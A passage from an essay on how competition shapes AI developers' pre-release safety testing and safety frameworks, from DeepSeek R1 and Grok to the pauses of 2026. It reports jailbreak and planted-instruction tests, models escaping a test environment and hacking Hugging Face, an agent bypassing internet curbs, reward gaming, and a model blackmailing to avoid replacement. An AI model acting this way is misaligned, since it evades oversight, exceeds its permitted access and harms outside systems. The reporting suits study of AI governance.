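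Disney made a similar arrangement two years later. According to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, it hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees, including the former chief executive, and expected to pay them $180 million over three years. It also offered $20 million for a licence to the technology. About 20 employees remained at Character.AI, whose app had 12 million monthly users. The judge declined, at least for now, to approve the releases from legal liability that Disney and the departing employees had negotiated.

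Character.AI's effect on larger companies came almost entirely through its researchers. Its app opened more than two months before ChatGPT, but Google did not declare a code red over it. Google's gain from the rehiring was partly temporary. Shazeer left again in June 2026 to lead research on model architecture at OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*.

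### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's schedule

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, released the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem at length before it answers, and anyone can download and modify its weights. A week later its popularity shook stock markets, because the model seemed to undermine the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power.

DeepSeek disclosed far more about how it trained R1 than OpenAI had about its reasoning models, o1 and o3 (Fortune, 2025). It disclosed much less about safety. The paper released with R1 mentioned a late training stage meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful, but it included no results from tests for dangerous capabilities like those in OpenAI's system cards.

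Researchers at the network company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania soon ran their own tests of DeepSeek's R1. They took 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse, on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They used an automated jailbreak, a program that looks for wording that gets a model to comply. R1 blocked none of the 50. The researchers reported that the jailbreak succeeded 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, 64% against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 36% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview.

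R1 did worst, but Meta's model was only two answers better on a test of just 50 prompts. o1-preview, the only other reasoning model tested, did best, which suggests that R1's weakness was not inevitable in a reasoning model. The test measured how easily the safeguards gave way, not how much the answers would help a criminal.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later version of R1 in September 2025. With a common jailbreaking technique, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. When the models acted as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, DeepSeek's was on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it was working with. The department used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI, so the centre had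 an interest in the outcome. That interest is unlikely to explain such a large gap, particularly since Cisco had found the same weakness.

OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to R1 within days, calling it "an impressive model" and the new competition "invigorating", and said "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* took this to mean that OpenAI would accelerate some upcoming products. The heads of large developers rarely say publicly that a start-up's launch will change their schedule.

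However, it is hard to find a safety test that OpenAI shortened as a result. It released o3-mini on 31 January, four days after the post, but DeepSeek cannot have cut that model's testing short. Altman had announced on 17 January, before R1 came out, that outside safety researchers had tested the model and that it would ship in about two weeks.

Deep research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, is a better candidate. OpenAI launched it on 2 February and published its system card on 25 February. The company said it had done the safety testing before the launch, so the late card may reflect only a delay in writing up the results. METR's short testing windows for GPT-4.5 and o3 also date from that spring, when OpenAI had several competitors.

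R1 may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to offer a model with downloadable weights. Shortly after R1's release, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open models, and in March he announced that it would release one. An analyst interviewed by Fortune (2025) did not see this as a big reaction to DeepSeek, because some customers need models they can run in their own data centres or on their own devices, which OpenAI could not then offer. In July, OpenAI postponed the model for more safety tests because it could not recall the weights once they were public. If DeepSeek did prompt the release, competition led OpenAI to launch a riskier kind of product, but OpenAI still took extra time to test it.

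OpenAI was meanwhile investigating whether DeepSeek had "improperly distilled" its models by using their answers to train its own. Distillation can save a developer much of the cost of matching a rival model's abilities, but it does not automatically transfer that model's safeguards.

DeepSeek has since published more on safety. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1, with a safety assessment in the supplementary material. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, roughly equal to that of GPT-4o in May 2024, and said that an additional system that screens risky conversations made it considerably safer. This improved disclosure, but it came eight months after the release. The screening protects only people who use a service that includes it, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

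### xAI and Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) pointed out that Musk had for years called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The day before the launch, an earlier Grok model had posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X. xAI had instructed the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, but later blamed the behaviour on a different set of instructions. Willison (2025) passed on an objection from another programmer, Ian Bicking, that a small change to the instructions does not push other models into racism. If Bicking was right, xAI had also been less careful than other developers in training the model.

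Safety researchers at two competitors criticised the launch. Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that xAI had published nothing about how it had evaluated Grok 4 for safety. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Barak also objected to Grok's new companion characters, which he thought would make users more emotionally dependent on chatbots. Both men worked for companies that stood to gain if customers distrusted xAI, but anyone could check that xAI had not published a system card.

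Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said at the time that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card with results in August, about six weeks after the launch. Earlier that year, Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, and in April OpenAI had declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI therefore did not start the decline in disclosure, but it went further than the larger companies by launching its most capable model without a card.

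xAI then published model cards more regularly, with one for Grok 4 Fast in September 2025 and another for Grok 4.1 in November. These did not prevent its worst scandal, which began around the end of December, when users of X started asking Grok's image tool to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X, and California's attorney general and the European Commission opened their own.

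xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which left the tool available to anyone willing to pay. In mid-January, after further protests, the company said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It had announced a restriction within about two weeks of the outcry, so it could probably have introduced one before launch. A few hours of red teaming would very likely have exposed the problem, since users found it by making simple requests.

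xAI had a commercial reason to be permissive. It had marketed Grok as less restricted than other chatbots and had given its image generator a "spicy" mode. A developer that arrives late can attract users by allowing what its established competitors refuse, much as Stable Diffusion did against DALL-E 2 in 2022. Competition of this kind can weaken safeguards even when the company has plenty of time for testing, because a fault in the eyes of a safety reviewer may be a selling point to the company.

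It is much harder to show that xAI changed its rivals' behaviour. xAI was only one of several competitors that reportedly led OpenAI to shorten its testing of o3. Researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI's lack of documentation, and Anthropic and Google continued to publish system cards for their major models.

### Money and willingness

A company with 86 employees and heavy losses cannot afford fine-tuning tests and human evaluators on the scale of OpenAI's work on GPT-4o each time it changes its product.

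But these three companies could have caught their most obvious failures without expensive tests. Cisco said that its test of R1 cost less than $50. Character.AI did not need any testing to decide that a 13-year-old should not spend hours a day with a simulated lover. Lack of money is an even weaker excuse for xAI, which had just raised $10 billion in debt and equity when it launched Grok 4. It has since become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, so it is no longer a small developer.

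Other young companies published more about their safety tests than the incumbents did. OpenAI released a system card with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, when it still had little business to protect. Google opened Bard a week later without a comparable account of its tests. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages, which described an experiment in which the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was much shorter. A company that publishes more has not necessarily tested more, but it is hard to write a long card with unflattering results without having done the tests.

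Large companies also released products carelessly. Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, and Microsoft missed users' complaints about its chatbot in India. A company's size is therefore a poor guide to how carefully it reviews its products. Its leaders' priorities and how much it has to lose seem to matter more. Small companies usually have less to lose, so a start-up is more likely to be careless if its founders do not already care about safety.

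### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

If some start-ups will not test voluntarily, governments could require them to. Advocates of open models argue that such rules would mainly help the largest companies. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulation that would leave AI in the hands of a few firms. Both sides had a commercial interest, since those three companies sold access to models they kept on their own computers, while Meta gave its models away and would have been hurt by limits on doing so.

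Frazier (2026), who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, compares AI with the drug industry in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*. In his view, long trials and uncertain approval have made it almost impossible for new drug companies to compete and have left established ones comfortable with their old products. He argues that vague liability rules could similarly discourage AI developers from trying new methods, including safer ones. Frazier would rather rely on customers, whom he expects to reward safer models if they know how safe each one is and have enough to choose from. He suggests that Grok's risks may already be making companies slower to adopt it than ChatGPT. He concedes that having more leading developers may make the worst outcomes more likely, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over it.

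The argument about costs is sound, because a $500,000 test is trivial for Google but could consume much of a small company's budget. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies. California's SB 53, for example, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But an exemption based on revenue could also cover a company like Character.AI, which had very little revenue but millions of young users. For companion apps, a threshold based on the number of minors who use the product would make more sense.

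Relying on customers, as Frazier does, works best when the buyer understands the risk and would suffer the harm, as when a bank chooses a model for its own staff. It works badly for a 14-year-old who is attached to a chatbot and does not want to leave. It does not protect a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered with Grok, because she is not the customer. Character.AI eventually failed as a business, but it made its changes for children after lawsuits and regulatory pressure, and its users had not left for a safer competitor.

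Frazier also proposes that governments pay for shared computing facilities and for joint research on making models safe. This would help developers that want to run tests they cannot afford. It would have done little to change xAI's launch of Grok 4, because xAI already had the money.

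## Anthropic: a withheld model, and safety policies that depend on rivals

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a year-old start-up, had trained a chatbot called Claude but chose not to release it. It kept Claude for safety research and said that it did not want to set off a race or speed up progress in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, and said that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed by then.

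Anthropic had no established business to protect, so its decision to withhold Claude can't be explained the way an incumbent's caution usually is. It may have lacked the computing capacity to serve a popular chatbot, in which case it gave up less by waiting than it appears. The delay also did little to postpone a race between developers. If OpenAI released ChatGPT partly to get ahead of Anthropic, as The Atlantic's account suggests, Claude put pressure on a competitor before it was released. To avoid a race, a developer would have to keep its model secret as well as withhold it, which is hard when staff move between companies so often.

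Outsiders have guessed that the delay cost Anthropic billions of dollars, reasoning that Claude could have gained the first-mover advantage that went to ChatGPT. Nobody can calculate the figure, because it depends on whether the public would have liked Claude as much as ChatGPT. Anthropic probably gave up its best chance to lead the consumer market, but it did not suffer lasting damage. When it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, investors valued it at $2 trillion on the first day and at around $1.3 trillion soon afterwards, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

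### The race to the top

Anthropic then tried to influence its competitors by example. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies and that these would become industry standards or shape laws. It calls this a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them.

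The argument starts from the premise that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that hiring is one way good choices spread. When candidates join because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

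The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and doubts it, because candidates who want to fit in may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. His larger objection is that Anthropic pursues this strategy while racing to build the most capable models, which pushes its competitors to build faster too. He argues that a company could also set a good example from second place. This objection is serious because a competitor's better safety policy is worth less if the competitor has less time to apply it.

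Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks "within a few months" of its own. The publication dates in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) roughly support this. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. The South Korean internet company Naver and the coding start-up Magic published theirs that summer. Seven more developers published theirs within two weeks in February 2025: Meta, the Emirati company G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (in draft), Cohere and Nvidia.

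Those seven almost certainly published when they did because of governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers had promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Google DeepMind's framework came out four days before the Seoul summit began. OpenAI's framework is the best evidence of Anthropic's influence, but the British government had also described in 2023 what such policies should contain. Anthropic's example may have influenced the governments too. The company says its principles helped to inform laws in California, New York and the European Union, which is plausible because governments had few other examples to work from. Anthropic's effect is therefore very hard to separate from that of governments.

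In a race to the top, companies should also have copied the strongest parts of each other's policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic was also the only developer to describe in detail an executive responsible for risk. The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and strict standards from older industries may be unfair to a new one. But the gap between the median of 18% and the possible 54% suggests that competitors copied the idea of a framework much more readily than its demanding parts.

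### From threshold to safeguard

A safety framework is a set of if-then promises. The developer names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and tests whether any of its models has reached it. If one has, the developer must put specified safeguards in place. If it cannot do so in time, a strict framework requires it to pause.

For example, Anthropic's policy required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. They also include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. Anthropic activated ASL-3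 in May 2025 and says it developed better classifiers because it needed to comply with the policy.

The developer also has to decide when to test. Anthropic at first required comprehensive tests every three months. In October 2024 it changed this to after six months of accumulated improvements, or sooner if a model's effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency, had quadrupled (Anthropic, 2026). The company had completed one round of tests three days late and decided that the short interval led to rushed work.

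Testing rarely shows clearly whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. A company under more commercial pressure could interpret the same results as justifying a release, and outsiders could not easily prove it wrong.

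Safeguards such as classifiers cost money and annoy some customers, but a pause gives competitors time. A company therefore has the most reason to consider what its rivals are doing when it is deciding whether to pause.

### Clauses that refer to competitors

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The new version allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system without comparable safeguards whose capabilities are "High" or "Critical", the framework's two danger levels. Zhu notes that OpenAI disclosed the change in its changelog. The framework requires OpenAI to first confirm that real-world risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, withholding it does less to prevent harm.

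In September 2025 Google DeepMind also changed its framework. When deciding whether to release a model, the company may now consider how much risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. The previous framework did not mention this comparison.

Anthropic had made the firmest promise, and weakened it in stages. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, it promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready. This change was smaller than it sounds, because the temporary measures still had to give the same level of assurance as those safeguards.

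Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", wording that set no condition about competitors.

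Anthropic removed it in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. Of the recommendations it writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix describes two situations in which it will still delay a highly capable model, by which it meant one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

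- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then delay until it can "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors".

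In a third situation, where a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay.

These clauses do not cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic is then neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by careful competitors, so the policy does not require it to wait. Both promises to delay also require evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which Anthropic will rarely have. The company concedes that it will often have to rely on its own judgment.

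Anthropic changed the rule mainly because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is unusually direct evidence that competition affects review before release, because the company gives the reason in the policy itself. However, Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it changed the rule because it expected competitors to be careless, rather than in response to a particular launch.

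Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement: it could not measure its thresholds precisely, American politics had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company alone. A report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The last reason would apply even to a company without competitors, but that company could wait until the security existed without losing ground to rivals.

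The new policy also makes it harder for executives to use competitors as an excuse without anyone noticing, although it does not stop them from releasing a model. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because others are creating similar risks anyway, it must publish a comparison with those competitors and explain how it affected the decision. When this reason is important to the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the company's risk report.

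Reactions differed on how much Anthropic had given up. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company but wrote in a personal capacity, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He admitted that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". GovAI, a research institute, wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

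That worry applies to all of these clauses, because one careless company can lower the standard for everyone if each developer may relax when another does. Stelling and colleagues warned of such a collective weakening before Anthropic made its change. But a conditional promise can be more credible than an unconditional one, and in some economic models it can support restraint. The three largest developers of closed models adopted their clauses within eleven months of each other, but there is no evidence that one copied another. None appears to have announced using its clause.

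### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic had revised its policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, of 2 April, added that the company remained free to pause in situations the appendix does not cover and would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic described this as a clarification. The wording is a weaker commitment than a requirement to pause, though Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models in November.

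Version 3.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The changes in version 3.4, of 8 July, were more mixed. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, but it now shares the completely unredacted reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information is very sensitive.

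Version 3.4 keeps the two promises to delay, with the same wording. Both depend on whether a model counts as highly capable, which Anthropic now says is true only if the model crosses its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has revised that threshold twice. In July it specified that the threshold is not crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The definition makes sense for that purpose, but it also means that Anthropic could have AI systems that are extremely useful as researchers without triggering either promise.

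Some of Anthropic's non-binding goals have produced results. One was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic built an automated system for this and met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company judged its own success, but it had published the goal and its target date in advance.

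OpenAI's rule on competitors may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that models must pass a safety review before each new stage of development and that the new requirements slow its releases. It does not seem to have published the finished framework by then, so it is unclear whether it will keep the clause on other developers.

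### How often developers weaken their promises

To check whether the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic were exceptions, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected all 43 public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions commitment by commitment. This produced 710 entries, including both the commitments in the earlier versions and those added later.

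Zhu called a change material if it affected what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. He then recorded whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. If a change strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, he counted the commitment as weaker.

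Of the 306 existing commitments that companies materially changed, 230, or 75%, became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. The share was still 70% when Zhu excluded mixed changes. If the 173 new commitments are included, weakening makes up just under half of all material changes. About 230 other commitments did not change materially.

He also checked whether the company's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, disclosed each change. Eight of the twelve revisions had such an account. His strict standard required the account to show that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction, though a specific enough description of a group of commitments could also meet it. Companies failed to meet this standard for 64% of 392 material changes. The share was 30% under a lenient standard, which also accepts a mention of the affected group without the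 direction.

| Developer and revision | Changed commitments that became weaker, disappeared or moved | New commitments | Changes not identified: strict / lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 of 57 (82%) | 22 | 56% / 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 of 60 (93%) | 26 | 67% / 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 of 32 (94%) | 10 | 57% / 24% |
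| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 8 | 75% / 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 of 16 (38%) | 11 | 48% / 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 57 | 67% / 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 9 of 13 (69%) | 8 | 86% / 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 9 | 71% / 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (February 2025 to June 2026) | 43 of 66 (65%) | 22 | No account published |

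OpenAI and Anthropic weakened the largest shares of their commitments, in the same revisions that introduced their clauses about competitors. This fits the idea that competition loosened their promises generally. But both companies wrote their first frameworks early, before anyone knew which promises were practical. Companies that promised less at first also had less to weaken, and Anthropic had made the most commitments. Its framework also scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' comparison, which came out before version 3.0.

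The count gives every change the same weight. Microsoft now discusses improvements to its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six, and this counts as much as Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause. Meta made a much more important change when it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model, and it listed this in its changelog. OpenAI dropped its promise to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models, leaving only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and did not include the change among the twelve items in its changelog. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling of the rate of progress, from its threshold for AI research and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

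Companies also disclosed weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. Under the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. Under the lenient standard, the rates were similar, at 33% and 30%. So companies usually mentioned the area in which they had weakened a commitment but often did not say that they had weakened it. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more interested in the new measures.

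A version of Claude helped Zhu code all 710 entries in a first pass. Zhu individually checked 244 of them and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. He then had the model repeat the work three times and re-examined every entry where any repeat differed from his coding. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. They agreed closely with him on the direction of change, but their agreement on whether a company had announced the change was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Zhu was the only human coder, and he had also written the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested.

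The 75% is more reliable than the figures on disclosure, because re-examination lowered it only from 77%, while the lenient disclosure figure fell from 53% to 30%. Anthropic's models judged Anthropic's own policies, an obvious conflict of interest, but the high share of weakening they found at Anthropic gives no sign that they favoured the company.

### What might explain the weakening

Zhu's study measures the direction of changes and whether companies disclosed them, but not their causes, and competition is only one possible cause. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests because the shorter one led to hurried work. This change counts as weakening, but it may have improved the company's testing. Companies may also have found that detailed rules became outdated as models changed.

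California's SB 53 gives companies another reason to promise less. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a vague promise is harder to violate than a precise one. But legal caution alone is unlikely to explain the weakening, which began in 2024 and did not increase after the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The share was 78% in revisions before that date and 72% in those after it. Companies may have anticipated the law, and there are too few revisions to rule out an effect.

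Researchers could use Zhu's published data to look for the effect of competition by recording the reason the company gave for each weakened commitment and whether it mentioned other developers. This would work for Anthropic's pledge to pause and OpenAI's clause on competitors. Most of the others may have no stated reason, because the companies' accounts clearly identified only 30% of the weakened commitments.

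## The pauses of 2026: restraint while competition continued

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training regardless of what competitors did. But over the next nine months, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times for safety reasons. Both had close rivals, so these pauses are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition prevents any developer from slowing down. However, most of the work they stopped was internal training and testing, and they kept selling their existing products.

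### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and receives a score for each result, so a badly sealed environment could let it reach real systems.

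OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It already had another reason for caution, having said on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. On 18 August OpenAI had yet to move many of Astra's training runs and tests to more secure environments, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Fortune reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

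OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The large run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it did not delay GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra came from the company's largest training run yet. OpenAI says it also delayed parts of that model's development and release, but it gives no original date, so outsiders cannot work out how long the delay was. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave a figure only for monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

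OpenAI did report safety improvements over that time. In tests with prompts meant to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the kind of evaluation that had gone wrong in July. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of those tests, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results, though, and it designed the simulation around a failure it already knew about.

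In late September OpenAI paused work again. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company halted a training run after an agent in it got around restrictions on internet access. It also paused other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It is unclear how long the pause lasted.

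OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the previous Astra for reliably staying within its scope. If the report is right, this is one of the clearest examples of precautionary review working at any large developer, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over a fault its own tests had found while Anthropic and Google were both releasing new models.

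### Anthropic's pauses before and after July

Anthropic had begun earlier. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had started to game its rewards. In April it began a freeze of about a month on all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks its models train on. Staff had been producing these tasks faster than the company could vet them. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems such as broken set-ups or ways for a model to cheat.

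That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. This was a sacrifice, since new features attract customers. But Anthropic published this account on 31 August, after its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. By then it had an obvious interest in showing that it had been careful all along. It had also frozen changes to the training tasks, which is less drastic than stopping training.

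After those incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones too. It also suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August, the evaluations were running again under stricter rules and most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk environments still needed manual checks. xAI, which did not wait for either company, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026).

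Halting evaluations is an odd form of restraint, because the evaluations are a precaution. A company that suspends them and keeps releasing models on schedule is reviewing less, at least for a while. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and it is unclear whether the halt reduced the time for testing that model.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

Anthropic distinguishes pacing within one company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the whole field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. Employees of leading AI companies had already asked for help with coordination in an open letter dated July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Its 1,171 signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub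 Pachocki.

They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It is rare for so many insiders to agree in public on how competition affects their own employers. Still, they were describing the industry in general and did not identify any test that a company had cut. They also asked for less than the letter's title suggests, since they wanted the option of a slowdown, not an immediate one.

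On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called on companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, though he did not want them to stop training. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. And the models that attacked Hugging Face had done little damage only because they were not more capable. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of models could take over the entire internet. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because researchers could learn so little from the weak models of the time, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

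Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which would take away some of its privacy. Limiting the rate of progress could weaken its competitive position and would require other companies to agree. It would probably also require the government's involvement, because competitors that agree to slow down together can run into legal trouble.

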